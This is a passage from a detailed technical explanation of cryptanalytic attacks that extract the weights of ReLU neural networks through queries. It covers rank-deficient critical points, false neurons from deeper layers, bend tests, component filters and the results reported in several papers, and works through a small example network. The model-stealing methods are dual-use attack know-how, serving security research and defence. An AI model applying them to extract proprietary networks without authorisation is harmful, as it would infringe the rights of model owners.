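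Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. No neuron then blocks its input completely, so the number of active neurons no longer limits the rank, although a layer with few neurons still limits it.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU in an attack designed for networks that return only class labels. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU, depending on the random seed, and none with ReLU. This result fits the explanation based on rank but is weak evidence for it, because the advantage did not hold for every architecture and layer, and their program used gradients, hidden activations and true weights that a real attacker would not have.

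### Intersecting two solution spaces

A rank-deficient point still rules out most weight vectors. Another critical point of the same neuron, in a region with a different activation pattern, usually rules out different ones. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the vectors that neither point rules out.

Let L be any solution at the first point, and let e₁, …, eₖ be a basis of the kernel of Γᵀ there, restricted to the entries for active neurons. The number k is the number of active neurons minus the rank. Let L′ and f₁, …, fₘ be the corresponding vectors at the second point. The attacker solves

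L + μ₁e₁ + … + μₖeₖ = λL′ + ν₁f₁ + … + νₘfₘ.

The factor λ is needed because each point gives the weights only up to its own scale. Liu and colleagues write the kernel of Γ here, but the vectors have one entry per neuron in the previous layer, so they belong to the kernel of the transpose of Γ, as Abad and colleagues have it.

Each of the ℓ neurons in the previous layer that are active at both points gives one equation. The system therefore has ℓ equations in 1 + k + m unknowns: the k numbers μ, the m numbers ν and the factor λ.

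If there are no more equations than unknowns, the system usually has a solution even when the two points belong to different neurons. If there are more equations than unknowns, unrelated points fit only by coincidence. Liu and colleagues therefore merge two points only if the system has a solution and

ℓ > 1 + k + m.

When neither point is rank-deficient, k and m are zero and the condition becomes ℓ > 1, the rule for ordinary merging.

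Abad and colleagues reach nearly the same rule by comparing dimensions. Once scaling is allowed, the two sets of solutions are spaces of dimension 1 + k and 1 + m. Two unrelated spaces usually share only the zero vector if their dimensions add up to no more than the number of entries compared. Abad and colleagues require the sum to be strictly smaller than that number, so they need one more shared entry than Liu and colleagues do.

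Suppose the previous layer has eight neurons. Six are active at each point, and four are active at both. If the rank is 5 at both points, k and m are 1, and there are four equations in three unknowns. If the rank is 4 at both points, the four equations have five unknowns, so the attacker cannot test the match.

Passing the test does not guarantee that the weights are fully determined. If the earlier layers have the same activation pattern at both points, the two kernels are identical, so intersecting the solution spaces does not narrow the solutions. The attacker then needs more points with different patterns until only one solution remains, up to scale.

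### The right row without a test

In the example, the attacker can intersect the solutions at (8, 1.75) with the partial signature (0.2, −0.4, ?) from (4, 0). Only neurons 1 and 2 are active at both points, so there are two equations:

−0.6 − 5μ = 0.2λ,
−2.44 + 3μ = −0.4λ.

The solution is μ = −0.52 and λ = 10. Putting this μ into the third entry gives 1.08 − 4·0.52 = −1, so the complete row is (2, −4, −1), the true weights of neuron 4.

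However, the match fails the condition, because there are only two shared entries and 1 + k + m = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The system would therefore have had a solution for almost any partner. For example, the point (7, −1) of neuron 5 has the partial signature (−3, 4, ?). Intersecting this with the solutions at (8, 1.75) gives a row of about (3.82, −5.09, −2.45), which belongs to no neuron. The equations for the weights do not determine which of the two results is correct.

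In this case the attacker can use the bias to tell which row is correct, although Liu and colleagues do not count it in their condition. The correct row gives a bias of −2 at both points, while the false row gives about −13.27 at (8, 1.75) and 3.82 at (7, −1). Comparing the biases at the two points adds an equation without adding an unknown, so it works like one more shared entry.

Biswas and colleagues describe a related way to use this information in the label-only setting. They add equations for the positions of the critical points and solve for the weights and bias together. The added equations can determine a neuron even when the measured directions alone cannot, as long as the attacker knows the earlier layers precisely.

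### How many points become usable, and at what cost

In the MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, Liu and colleagues could use at least 90% of the critical points on the target layer by using intersections. An attacker who discarded every rank-deficient point in layer 4 would need about 15 times as many critical points to keep the same number.

Intersecting three points at once would make still more of them usable. Suppose three points share the same ℓ active neurons and each has a kernel of dimension k. Setting the three solutions equal gives 2ℓ equations in 3k + 2 unknowns, of which 3k come from the kernels and two are scaling factors. The equations outnumber the unknowns when ℓ > 1 + 1.5k, whereas a pair of points requires ℓ > 1 + 2k. With ℓ = 5 and k = 2, for example, three points are enough but two are not.

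Liu and colleagues still intersect only pairs, because larger groups would slow the attack considerably. A set of 3,000 critical points contains about a thousand times as many groups of three as pairs.

### The same shortage in sign recovery

Too low a rank also limits the method that finds all the signs of a layer together. The attacker takes small steps from an input and measures how much the output changes. Each output change is the sum of the changes in the target layer's neurons, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient that is zero if the neuron is inactive. Solving for the coefficients therefore shows which neurons are inactive at that input, and the attacker chooses their signs so that their values there are negative. Finding all the coefficients requires as many independent equations as the layer has neurons.

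Liu and colleagues collect the missing equations from several regions. The coefficients stay the same as long as the neurons in the target layer and all later layers keep their state, even if earlier neurons switch. So the attacker can combine measurements from all these regions in one system. These measurements need no additional scaling factor, unlike the weight equations from different critical points.

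In the same MNIST network, this gave enough equations to determine all the signs in layers 4, 5 and 8 when the previous layers were known exactly. Where there were still too few equations, Liu and colleagues first used the method that tests neurons one at a time. They then set the coefficients of the neurons it most confidently classified as inactive to zero and solved for the rest.

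## How critical points from deeper layers produce false neurons

The solution can be false even when a critical point gives enough equations to fix every weight, because the equations assume that the point belongs to the target layer. Carlini and colleagues explain that the attacker can easily rule out earlier layers because it already knows their weights. The attacker calculates the value of each neuron in those layers at the point and discards the point if any value is zero. This takes no queries, but it does not work for later layers, whose weights are still unknown.

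Many critical points come from layers other than the one being attacked. When Liu and colleagues attacked layer 4 of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, only 11.7% of the critical points belonged to that layer.

### What the equations return

Suppose the target is layer i, but the critical point belongs to a neuron with incoming weights a in a later layer n. Close to the point, layers i to n − 1 keep their activation pattern, so together they multiply any small change by the matrix

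M = Iₙ₋₁ Aₙ₋₁ · … · Iᵢ Aᵢ.

A step Δ in the input changes the outputs of layer i − 1 by Γᵢ₋₁Δ and the inputs of the deeper neuron by MΓᵢ₋₁Δ. The kink is therefore

c · |a·(MΓᵢ₋₁Δ)| = c · |(Mᵀa)·(Γᵢ₋₁Δ)|.

A neuron in the target layer with weights Mᵀa would produce the same kinks. These weights satisfy every equation, so the attacker cannot detect the mistake from the fit error, however many directions they probe. Measuring all of the network's outputs does not help either, because Abad and colleagues show that the change in the Jacobian has rank one whichever layer the neuron is in.

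If the deeper neuron is in the layer right after the target, its false weight on neuron j of layer i − 1 is

wⱼ = Σₖ aₖ · (Aᵢ)ₖⱼ,

where the sum runs over the active neurons k of layer i. Each term belongs to one path from neuron j through neuron k to the deeper neuron, and it is the product of the two weights along that path. For a neuron one layer further on, the paths have three weights:

wⱼ = Σₗ Σₖ aₗ · (Aᵢ₊₁)ₗₖ · (Aᵢ)ₖⱼ,

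with l running over the active neurons of layer i + 1. In general, the false weight is the sum over all paths through active neurons, with each path contributing the product of its weights. If half the neurons in each layer of 256 are active, there are 128 such paths to a neuron in the next layer and 16,384 to a neuron in the layer after that.

In the example network, treating neuron 4's critical point (4, 0) as a first-layer point gave the signature (−1, 3), or (1, −3) after dividing by the first entry. The path sum explains this result. Neurons 1 and 2 are active at (4, 0), so two paths lead from each input to neuron 4. The paths from x add up to 2·1 − 4·1 = −2, and the paths from y add up to 2·1 − 4·(−1) = 6. Together these totals give (−2, 6), which is a multiple of (1, −3), and no first-layer neuron has these weights.

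The false neuron also has a consistent bias. As long as layers i to n − 1 keep their pattern, the deeper neuron's value is an affine function of the outputs h of layer i − 1, (Mᵀa)·h + β for some constant β. This value is zero at the critical point, so the attacker can solve for the bias β. At (4, 0), the weights (1, −3) give a bias of −4.

### The argument for trusting repeated answers

Carlini and colleagues keep only the signatures that recur. They argue that two critical points from deeper layers will, with high probability, have different first-layer neurons active. The attack then works with a different linear map at each point and returns inconsistent results, so they conclude that a repeated vector must come from the target layer. They extend this reasoning to later target layers, where they expect points from the wrong layer to produce uncorrelated errors.

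Two critical points of neuron 4 behave as this argument predicts. At (4, 0) the attack on layer 1 returns (1, −3). At (−10/3, 4), where neurons 1 and 3 are active, the paths give

2·(1, 1) − 1·(0.5, 2) = (1.5, 0),

which becomes (1, 0) after scaling. The two answers are not proportional, so the attacker does not merge them.

Different patterns usually lead to different answers. If two patterns differ only in one neuron of the target layer, the answers for a neuron in the next layer differ by the target-layer neuron's row times the weight connecting the two neurons. The answers can match only if this weight is zero, if it is so small that the difference falls within the matching tolerance, or if the change is parallel to the original answer. The assumption that the patterns nearly always differ is weaker.

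### Why false answers repeat

The point (5.5, 0.5) is also a critical point of neuron 4. The first-layer values there are 7, 3 and −1.25, so neurons 1 and 2 are active, as they are at (4, 0). The paths are the same at both points, so the attack again returns the false neuron (1, −3) with bias −4.

| Critical point of neuron 4 | Active first-layer neurons | Answer when attacking layer 1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
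| (4, 0) | 1 and 2 | (1, −3) | −4 |
| (5.5, 0.5) | 1 and 2 | (1, −3) | −4 |
| (−10/3, 4) | 1 and 3 | (1, 0) | 10/3 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |

The points (4, 0) and (5.5, 0.5) lie on the same straight piece of neuron 4's boundary, on the line x − 3y = 4. Any other point on this piece would give the same line. The false neuron's boundary would be the whole line, while the real boundary bends away from it at both ends of the piece.

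Liu and colleagues give the general counterargument. If two critical points of one deeper neuron have the same active neurons in every layer from the target layer up to the one just before the deeper neuron, then the matrix M is the same at both points. The deeper neuron's weights on its active inputs are also the same, apart from the scale of the measurement. The two answers are therefore proportional wherever both are known, and the attacker can merge them.

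The patterns in the layers before the target layer do not have to match, because they affect which entries of the answer are visible but not their values. Two points with different patterns in these layers can therefore supply each other's missing entries, as two partial signatures of a real neuron do. The bias β also agrees, because it depends only on the layers from the target onwards. A group of such points passes the usual consistency checks, even though its weights match no neuron in the target layer.

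The original argument is also about a typical pair of points, whereas the attack compares all pairs and needs only a few to match. Suppose every layer has eight neurons and all 256 activation patterns of the target layer are equally likely. Two critical points of a neuron in the next layer then match with probability 1/256. But 3,000 critical points spread evenly over 64 hidden neurons give about 47 per neuron, or 1,081 pairs, of which about four match on average.

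The original attack needs at least three matching points. In the same calculation, each next-layer neuron has about 0.25 matching groups of three, or about two across all eight neurons. With the coupon collector's estimate of 304 points for this network, there would be almost no such groups. Collecting more points helps the attacker complete the real neurons but also makes false ones more likely.

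False components can also make the attack stop too early, because they count towards the number of components it needs. If the attacker in the example finds three points each for neuron 1, neuron 2 and the false neuron (1, −3), they have three components for a layer of three neurons and stop without finding neuron 3. They would then calculate the inputs to the second layer from the wrong neurons.

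This problem had little chance to arise in the networks attacked in 2020, which had at most three hidden layers. The last hidden layer could not produce false neurons in this way because no hidden layer follows it. According to Liu and colleagues, selecting components by size works only for shallow networks, which have comparatively few critical points from deeper layers. In layer 4 of their MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, components from deeper layers were among the 16 largest.

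### The counting argument in later work

The older argument remained in use after Liu and colleagues published their objection. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) attacked networks whose neurons multiply negative values by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. They derived how the false answer depends on the states of the neurons in between and counted the possible combinations of states, which number about 2 to the power of the total width of the layers from the target up to the deeper neuron. From this they concluded that two points of one deeper neuron are extremely unlikely to give the same vector. Their attack keeps the most frequent vectors, as many as the layer has neurons.

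This conclusion requires the combinations to be about equally likely, and counting the possible combinations does not show that they are. In the example network, three first-layer neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but the boundary of neuron 4 passes through only four of them, so any five critical points of neuron 4 must include two with the same pattern and the same answer.

The rule may have been adequate for the networks that Chen and colleagues attacked. Their MNIST networks with two hidden layers had 15 or 20 neurons in the first hidden layer, enough for 32,768 or about a million patterns, and the attack needs relatively few critical points. Those experiments did not test the rule on long stacks of narrow layers, where Liu and colleagues found the problem.

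*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) accepts the objection and gives it as one reason to use side channels (information that leaks from the hardware running the network) instead.

### The right weights from the wrong neuron

At (0, 0), another critical point of neuron 4, only neuron 1 is active in the first layer, so all paths to neuron 4 pass through neuron 1. The attack on layer 1 returns 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2). This scales to (1, 1), which is the true signature of neuron 1, even though the point is not on neuron 1's boundary.

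The same thing happens whenever exactly one neuron in the target layer is active. The matrix Iᵢ then removes every row of Aᵢ except that neuron's, so Mᵀa must be a multiple of the remaining row. This holds for a critical neuron in any deeper layer, whichever neurons are active in between. The two points therefore need not share a pattern or even belong to the same deeper neuron.

If a layer between the target and the deeper neuron has only one active neuron, all paths between the two pass through that neuron. The attack then returns the same false weights as it would at one of that neuron's own critical points with the same activation pattern in the layers before it. A single false component can therefore contain points from neurons in several layers.

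In the single-neuron case, the point (0, 0) belongs to a deeper layer but still gives correct weights for the target layer, although the earlier examples seemed to suggest that such points give wrong ones. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against treating every component that merges with deeper points as false. They found two such neurons in their experiments and describe the case as very rare, even in small networks.

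The bias distinguishes the two boundaries. A neuron with weights (1, 1) whose value is zero at (0, 0) must have a bias of 0, while neuron 1 has a bias of 1. Neuron 1's boundary is the line x + y = −1, and neuron 4's boundary near (0, 0) is the parallel line x + y = 0.

In general, let hₖ be the output of the only active neuron in the target layer. In the scale of that neuron's true weights, the deeper point gives the bias bₖ − hₖ instead of bₖ. Since the neuron is active, hₖ is positive, so the two biases can never be exactly equal. They may still be close. Neuron 5 has critical points at which only neuron 2 or only neuron 3 is active, so all three first-layer signatures in the example also appear on second-layer boundaries:

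| Deeper critical point | Only active first-layer neuron | Its true bias | Bias from the deeper point | Bias difference in SimBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −2.75) | 2 | −2 | −2.75 | 0.16 |
| (−8.8, 5) | 3 | −5 | −5.6 | 0.06 |

The last column shows the results of the comparison that Wu and colleagues designed for similar neurons in the same layer. This comparison would also separate these boundaries if the threshold is below 0.06 and the measurement error is smaller than the threshold.

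An attacker who compares only the weights would put (0, 0) in the same component as the real critical points of neuron 1. This doesn't affect the recovered weights, but the original attack calculates the bias from a single critical point in the component. If that point is (0, 0), the attack places the boundary of neuron 1 on the wrong line.

Liu and colleagues also mention a possible benefit for sign recovery. If the attacker knows an input at which all neurons of the target layer are inactive, they can choose each neuron's sign so that its value there is negative. In the example, (−1, −1) is such an input, and the output is constant near it. But a constant output does not prove that the whole layer is inactive. The output is also constant near (−0.4, −0.4), where neuron 1 is active, because neurons 4 and 5 are both inactive there. An attacker who relied on that point would give neuron 1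 the wrong sign.

### Why narrow networks suffer most

Two critical points from deeper layers normally give the same answer only if every neuron in the intervening layers is in the same state at both. More neurons make this less likely, because they cut the input space into smaller regions with different patterns of states.

How quickly the risk falls depends on how evenly the neurons switch. The table gives the probability that each neuron in a layer has the same state at both of two critical points, assuming the neurons switch independently and are all active equally often.

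| Neurons in the layer | Each active at 50% of points | Each active at 80% | Each active at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 4.6% | 73% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 0.2% | 53% |
| 256 | about 10⁻⁷⁵% | about 10⁻⁴¹% | 0.004% |

A neuron in the next layer needs a match only in the target layer, while a neuron two layers past the target needs a match in two layers, which squares these probabilities if the layers are independent and equally wide. Neurons close to the target layer should therefore produce most of the false components, unless deeper neurons supply far more of the critical points.

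Trained neurons often switch unevenly, and some do not switch at all. In layer 5 of the MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, only six neurons changed state within the region that Liu and colleagues searched. The states of the other two cannot be used to distinguish any pair of points there, so the layer has at most 64 patterns instead of 256.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect in the much wider network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons. They attacked layer 4 with 100,000 critical points and obtained 189 components of more than two points. Only three of these, or 1.6%, did not belong to the target layer. They contained 3, 3 and 4 points, while 157 components had at least 20. In this network, raising the minimum size would therefore remove the false components.

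Even three false components are more than the 50% column predicts, since a match across 256 neurons that are each active half the time is practically impossible. Some patterns must therefore recur much more often than others, even in a wide network. The measurement covers only one layer of one network, so it does not establish how wide a layer must be before false neurons stop mattering.

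## Tests that discard false solutions

The attacker removes false neurons in stages because no single test identifies the layer of a critical point. Some tests discard individual critical points, and others discard whole components.

### Critical points of recovered layers

The attacker first discards every critical point where a recovered neuron's value is zero. Carlini and colleagues note that this works even before sign recovery, because reversing a neuron's sign does not change where its value is zero.

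They also avoid finding most of these points in the first place. The attacker first calculates where a line crosses the recovered boundaries, then searches only the intervals between the crossings. In the example network, the line x = 2 crosses the first-layer boundaries at y = −3, 0 and 2, so an attacker who knows the first layer and searches from y = −4 to y = 6 searches four separate intervals. The attacker finds corners at y = −12/7, −2/3 and 32/7, all of which belong to the second layer.

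The calculations need no queries, and the attacker saves queries by skipping known corners. Rounding errors make the recovery imprecise, so the attacker has to treat very small values as zero. This occasionally discards a deeper neuron's critical point that lies close to a known boundary. If the attacker missed a neuron in an earlier layer, that neuron's critical points pass the test and look like points from the target layer or a deeper one.

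### Answers that recur

The original attack then counts how often each answer occurs and keeps only components with more than two critical points. This takes no further queries.

This rule lets through false neurons from deeper layers, and it also discards real neurons that the search finds too rarely. If a random search finds an average of five critical points for a neuron, it has about a 12% chance of finding fewer than three.

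Abad and colleagues use a similar frequency argument for the columns of the Jacobian difference, but they warn that it may assign a signature to the wrong layer.

### The bend test

The boundary of a target-layer neuron can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and the attacker knows all of those. A bend anywhere else proves that the neuron belongs to a deeper layer. The test looks for such bends in four steps:

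1. From the partial signature w, calculate the normal of the flat piece of boundary at the critical point, Γᵀw. This normal is correct even if w is a false solution, because w reproduces all the measured kinks.
2. Choose a direction perpendicular to the normal, which runs along the flat piece, and calculate how far the piece should extend before it meets a recovered boundary.
3. Query the network just before that meeting point, on both sides of the predicted boundary, to see whether the kink is still there.
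4. If the kink is missing, discard the critical point as deeper. If it is present, try another direction.

Carlini and colleagues developed the test to find a critical point in the next layer, which they needed for sign recovery. Liu and colleagues apply the test to every critical point, using about 100 meeting points for each.

An attacker recovering the first layer has no previously recovered boundaries to consider, so the candidate's boundary should be a straight line. Suppose the attacker has found the critical point (4, 0), which belongs to neuron 4. The normal there is (−2, 6), so the candidate boundary is the line −2x + 6y + 8 = 0, which also passes through (−2, −2) and (10, 2). The attacker checks each point by taking a step of (−0.1, 0.3) from it and an equal step in the opposite direction.

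| Point on the line | Output after the step | Output at the point | Output after the step back | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| (−2, −2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (10, 2) | 0.45 | 1 | 1.55 | 0 |

There is a kink at (4, 0) but none at (−2, −2), so the attacker concludes that the line is not a first-layer boundary. The boundary of neuron 4 bends away from the line at (1, −1) and (46/7, 6/7).

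### Accounting for known bends

Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, the missing kink at (−2, −2) no longer counts against (4, 0), because a second-layer boundary should bend at (1, −1) and leave the line there.

The attacker can stop just before the known bend or calculate how the boundary continues after it. At (4, 0), the partial signature in the scale of the true weights is (2, −4, ?). Neuron 2 switches off at (1, −1), so the attacker subtracts its contribution from the normal:

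(−2, 6) − (−4) · (1, −1) = (2, 2).

The boundary should therefore continue along x + y = 0, which passes through the origin. The output is 3 at the origin, 3.4 at (0.1, 0.1) and 3 at (−0.1, −0.1). The second difference is 0.4, so there is a kink where the attacker expected one.

In the other direction, neuron 3 switches on at (46/7, 6/7). The attacker does not yet know neuron 4's weight on neuron 3, so they cannot predict the boundary's new direction from this critical point alone. They can test the boundary only up to that crossing.

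### What the bend test costs and where it fails

Calculating the normal and the meeting points takes no queries. If each check takes three queries, as in the table, 100 checks per critical point take 300, and testing 3,000 critical points takes at most 900,000. Liu and colleagues used nearly 20 million queries to recover the signatures of layer 4 in their MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, so the test would account for less than 5% of that total. The actual number should be lower, because a deeper point needs no further checks once it has failed one.

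If the attacker finds no unexplained bend, the critical point may still belong to a deeper layer. For example, the kink from (4, 0) is still present at (5.5, 0.5) because both points lie on the same flat piece of neuron 4's boundary. Repeating the test helps only if the boundary bends often enough in the region the attacker can check. If each check has an independent 1% chance of revealing a bend, about 37% of deeper-layer points will still pass 100 checks.

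The test probably becomes weaker as the attack moves to deeper layers. When more neurons have been recovered, a flat piece reaches a known boundary sooner, so an unknown neuron has less distance over which it could bend the piece. Liu and colleagues found that the test reduced the number of false solutions but was far from sufficient.

The test can also reject a real target-layer neuron, because a kink can be missing even where the boundary has not bent. At (2, −3), a critical point of neuron 1, neuron 5 is active and passes the kink on to the output. Neuron 1's boundary continues straight to (0, −1), but both second-layer neurons are inactive there, so the output is constant and shows no kink. An attacker who tested neuron 1 at (0, −1) would wrongly assign it to a deeper layer.

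The output is also constant near (−2, −2), so the missing kink there is weak evidence against (4, 0). The missing kink at (10, 2) is stronger evidence because the output changes around that point. The output can change only if every later layer has at least one active neuron, so a kink from the target layer would have a path to the output. It would be invisible only if a connecting weight were zero or several paths cancelled out. The attacker can therefore avoid most of these mistakes by ignoring missing kinks where the output is constant.

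Imprecision may also cause false rejections. Liu and colleagues search a box that extends 1,000 units from the origin along each axis. If the calculated direction is wrong by one part in 100,000, the predicted boundary is off by 0.01 at a distance of 1,000. A probing step much shorter than 0.01 would then miss the real boundary.

### Filtering whole components

After the bend test, the attacker merges the remaining critical points, using intersections where the equations are rank-deficient. Liu and colleagues then apply three filters to the resulting components.

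The first filter compares each component's size to the largest component's size. Components from deeper layers tend to be smaller because only points with matching activation patterns merge.

The second filter uses the critical points that failed the bend test. These points are known to be deeper, so a component that merges with many of them is probably deeper too. Liu and colleagues call the following quantity the noise ratio:

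τ = (number of merges with known deeper points) / (size of the component).

The third filter counts the weights missing from each component. Points with the same pattern in the later layers tend to vary less in the earlier ones, so a component from a deeper layer is often missing many weights.

| Filter | Discard the component if | Where they used this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size | it has less than 0.1 times as many points as the largest component | networks with eight hidden layers |
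| Noise ratio | τ is above 0.1 | layers of 8 neurons |
| Noise ratio | τ is above 0.2 | layers of 16 neurons |
| Missing entries | at least half the entries are missing and τ is above 0 | layers of 8 and 16 neurons |

None of the filters requires new queries, but the attacker has to compare every component with the discarded points.

In the example, suppose an attacker on the first layer has found three critical points on the same piece of neuron 4's boundary: (4, 0), (5.5, 0.5) and (2, −2/3). The bend test exposes only the first, because the attacker happened to check too close to the other two. Those two form a component with the false signature (1, −3). This component merges with the exposed point, so τ is 1/2 and the attacker discards the component.

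The filter depends on the bend test exposing enough points. A component from one deeper neuron survives if the test exposes fewer than about one in eleven of its points at a threshold of 0.1, or fewer than one in six at a threshold of 0.2. If the test exposes none of them, τ is zero and the filter for missing entries does not apply either, so only the size filter can remove the component.

### Real neurons that the filters discard

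The size filter favors neurons that switch often. If the largest component contains 400 critical points, the filter discards a real neuron with 39, even though 39 matching points would otherwise be strong evidence. Collecting more points may not help, because the largest component also grows.

The noise ratio can also discard a correct component. For example, the critical point (0, 0) of neuron 4 gives the correct weights of neuron 1. Suppose the attacker has found four real critical points of neuron 1 and the bend test has identified (0, 0) as deeper. The component for neuron 1 then has a τ of 1/4, which is above both thresholds.

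Liu and colleagues correct for this by starting with the components with a low τ, which almost certainly belong to the target layer. They finish recovering these neurons and can determine their signs with the method that tests neurons one at a time. If all of these neurons are inactive at a deeper critical point, that point no longer counts towards the τ of the component being tested. In the example, the attacker would recover neurons 2 and 3 first. Their values at (0, 0) are −2 and −5, so both are inactive. The attacker therefore ignores (0, 0), which reduces neuron 1's τ to zero, and keeps neuron 1.

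The correction takes extra queries if the attacker needs those signs early. Comparing biases would also distinguish (0, 0) from neuron 1's own critical points.

### The fourth layer, step by step

Liu and colleagues show the combined effect on layer 4 of their MNIST network with eight neurons per layer. They started with 3,000 critical points and followed the 16 largest components.

With the original method, these 16 included components from the target layer, components from deeper layers and false components caused by rank deficiency. Discarding the points that failed the bend test removed some of the deeper components and shrank others. Intersecting the solution spaces then removed the components caused by rank deficiency but left some deeper ones. The component filters removed these, leaving only components from the target layer.

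The final set contained seven of the layer's eight neurons. The eighth was inactive everywhere in the searched region, so it had no critical points there.

The attacker also cannot simply adjust the thresholds until the number of components equals the layer's known width. In this example, doing so would have added a false eighth neuron.

Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds from experience with the networks they attacked. They found a relative size of 0.1 sufficient in practice for eight hidden layers, and they used a different noise threshold for each of the two widths. They give no formula for setting these values from a network's architecture, so it is unclear how well the thresholds would work on other networks. An attacker who knows the architecture could train similar networks and tune the thresholds by checking the results against their known weights.

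### Size and variance in wide networks

In wide networks, false components are so rare and small that a fixed minimum size may be enough to discard them. In layer 4 of the network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, a minimum of five points would remove all three false components, along with nine that belong to the target layer. A minimum of 20 would remove the same three false components and 29 from the target layer.

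The main problem in wide networks is the time the attacker spends comparing critical points from deeper layers. Liu and colleagues therefore discard some of these points before merging, based on the variance of the recovered weights. In a wide network, a single critical point reveals enough weights to estimate this variance.

The idea is that a false weight, as a sum over many active paths, should vary more than a single real weight. Suppose the deeper neuron is L layers beyond the target, every layer has d neurons, and half of them are active. There are then (d/2)ᴸ active paths on average. If all weights have mean μ and variance σ², Liu and colleagues calculate the variance of a false weight as

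(d/2)ᴸ · [(σ² + μ²)ᴸ⁺¹ − μ²⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾].

For L = 0, the formula gives σ², the variance of a real weight in the target layer.

The derivation assumes that the weights are independent of each other and of the activation pattern. In a real network, training makes weights depend on each other, and a neuron's weights help determine whether it is active. The derivation also assumes that different paths share no weights or neurons. The second assumption makes no difference if the mean is zero, but otherwise the formula is only an approximation.

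Liu and colleagues conclude that the variance increases with depth, but the formula implies this only if the weights are large enough. With a mean of zero, it simplifies to

σ² · (dσ²/2)ᴸ,

so each additional layer multiplies the variance by dσ²/2. With 256 neurons per layer, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.28 and the variance grows. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives a factor of 0.32 and the variance shrinks. The factor is exactly 1 when σ² is 2/d, which is a common choice for the initial weights of ReLU networks.

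The attacker also doesn't know the scale of each signature. If all the false weights are ten times as large, dividing them by the reference kink cancels this difference. The formula therefore cannot fully explain why the test works on measured signatures, and the evidence for the test comes from experiments.

Liu and colleagues tested it on the 16-layer network with 100,000 critical points. They set upper limits on the variance that would keep 99%, 90% or 50% of the points from layer 4. At each limit, a smaller share of points passed from every deeper layer than from layer 4.

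Tightening the limit raised the proportion of points that belonged to layer 4 from 11.8% to 26.5%, but the proportion fell to 24.5% at the strictest limit. Even at its best, the test left almost three points from deeper layers for every one from layer 4, so the later steps are still necessary, although the test makes them faster.

The variance calculation takes no queries, but the test discards some points from the target layer, so the attacker has to search for replacements. The test can still be worthwhile, because the time for comparing pairs grows much faster with the number of points than the search time does. Raising the target layer's share from 11.8% to 26.5% lets the attacker compare less than half as many points and still have the same number from the target layer. Liu and colleagues estimate that this makes merging at least 5.1 times faster, but they could not measure the actual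 speedup because of hardware limits.

### Sorting critical points before computing signatures

All the methods so far, except skipping known corners, collect critical points from many layers and then sort them. In *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, Duan and Tang (2026) instead use the positions of the points to separate the layers before computing most of the signatures. They search along three parallel lines in the same plane.

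A first-layer boundary cuts the plane in a straight line, so the points where it crosses the three search lines are collinear. If the search lines are equally spaced, the middle point is exactly halfway between the other two. A deeper boundary that bends between the search lines usually breaks this relation.

In the example network, the attacker could search along x = −2, x = 2 and x = 6:

| Neuron | y at x = −2 | y at x = 2 | y at x = 6 | Halfway between the outer two |
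|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Unlike those of neuron 4, the crossings of neuron 3 lie on a straight line. But with the lines spaced differently, at x = 2, x = 4 and x = 6, the crossings of neuron 4 are at y = −2/3, 0 and 2/3. These all lie on the same flat piece, so neuron 4 would pass as a first-layer neuron. A real first-layer neuron could also fail the test if its kink were invisible on one of the lines.

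For a network with d₀ inputs, d₁ first-layer neurons and N hidden neurons in total, Duan and Tang reduce the number of queries for first-layer signatures from order N log N · d₀ to order d₁ · d₀. They do this by computing signatures mainly for first-layer neurons instead of for random critical points from the whole network.

To extend the method to the second layer, the attacker searches only where all first-layer neurons are active. Each second-layer boundary is flat in this region, so they can again look for crossings on a straight line.

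This version requires more inputs than first-layer neurons. With enough independent inputs, a single critical point in the region can be enough to recover all of a second-layer neuron's weights. The example network has two inputs and three first-layer neurons, so it does not meet the condition. Even when a network does, a search confined to this region cannot find second-layer neurons whose boundaries lie entirely outside the region.

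Duan and Tang tested the method on a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The table compares the resources that this method and earlier ones need for signature recovery.

| Layer | Time compared with existing methods | Queries compared with the state of the art |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Second | 3.7% | 0.1% |

The first-layer figure for queries is close to what the change in complexity suggests. The first layer has eight neurons, and the coupon collector's estimate for the whole network is 304 critical points, so the ratio is 2.6%.

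The method does not cover the third layer or beyond, where false neurons cause the most trouble. In the complete attack by Liu and colleagues on a network of the same shape, the first two layers accounted for about 19 of the 103 minutes spent on signature recovery and about 41 million of the 182 million queries. Even if recovering these layers took no time or queries, the attacker would still need about four fifths of both.

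## Weights that stay hidden, and how many layers have been recovered

A component that passes every filter can still lack the weight on any neuron that was inactive at all of its critical points. To recover a missing weight, the attacker starts from a known critical point and follows the boundary until the neuron becomes active.

### Following a boundary to a missing weight

The critical point (4, 0) of neuron 4 gives the weights 2 and −4 on neurons 1 and 2, but not the weight on neuron 3. From there, neuron 4's boundary runs to (46/7, 6/7), where neuron 3 switches on. Carlini and colleagues call this a double-critical point because it lies on the boundaries of both neurons 3 and 4.

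The bend there depends on the missing weight, so the attacker has to search for the next piece. In exact arithmetic, they could search along a line just beyond neuron 3's boundary and parallel to it. This is unstable in floating-point arithmetic, so the practical algorithm searches around a growing square instead.

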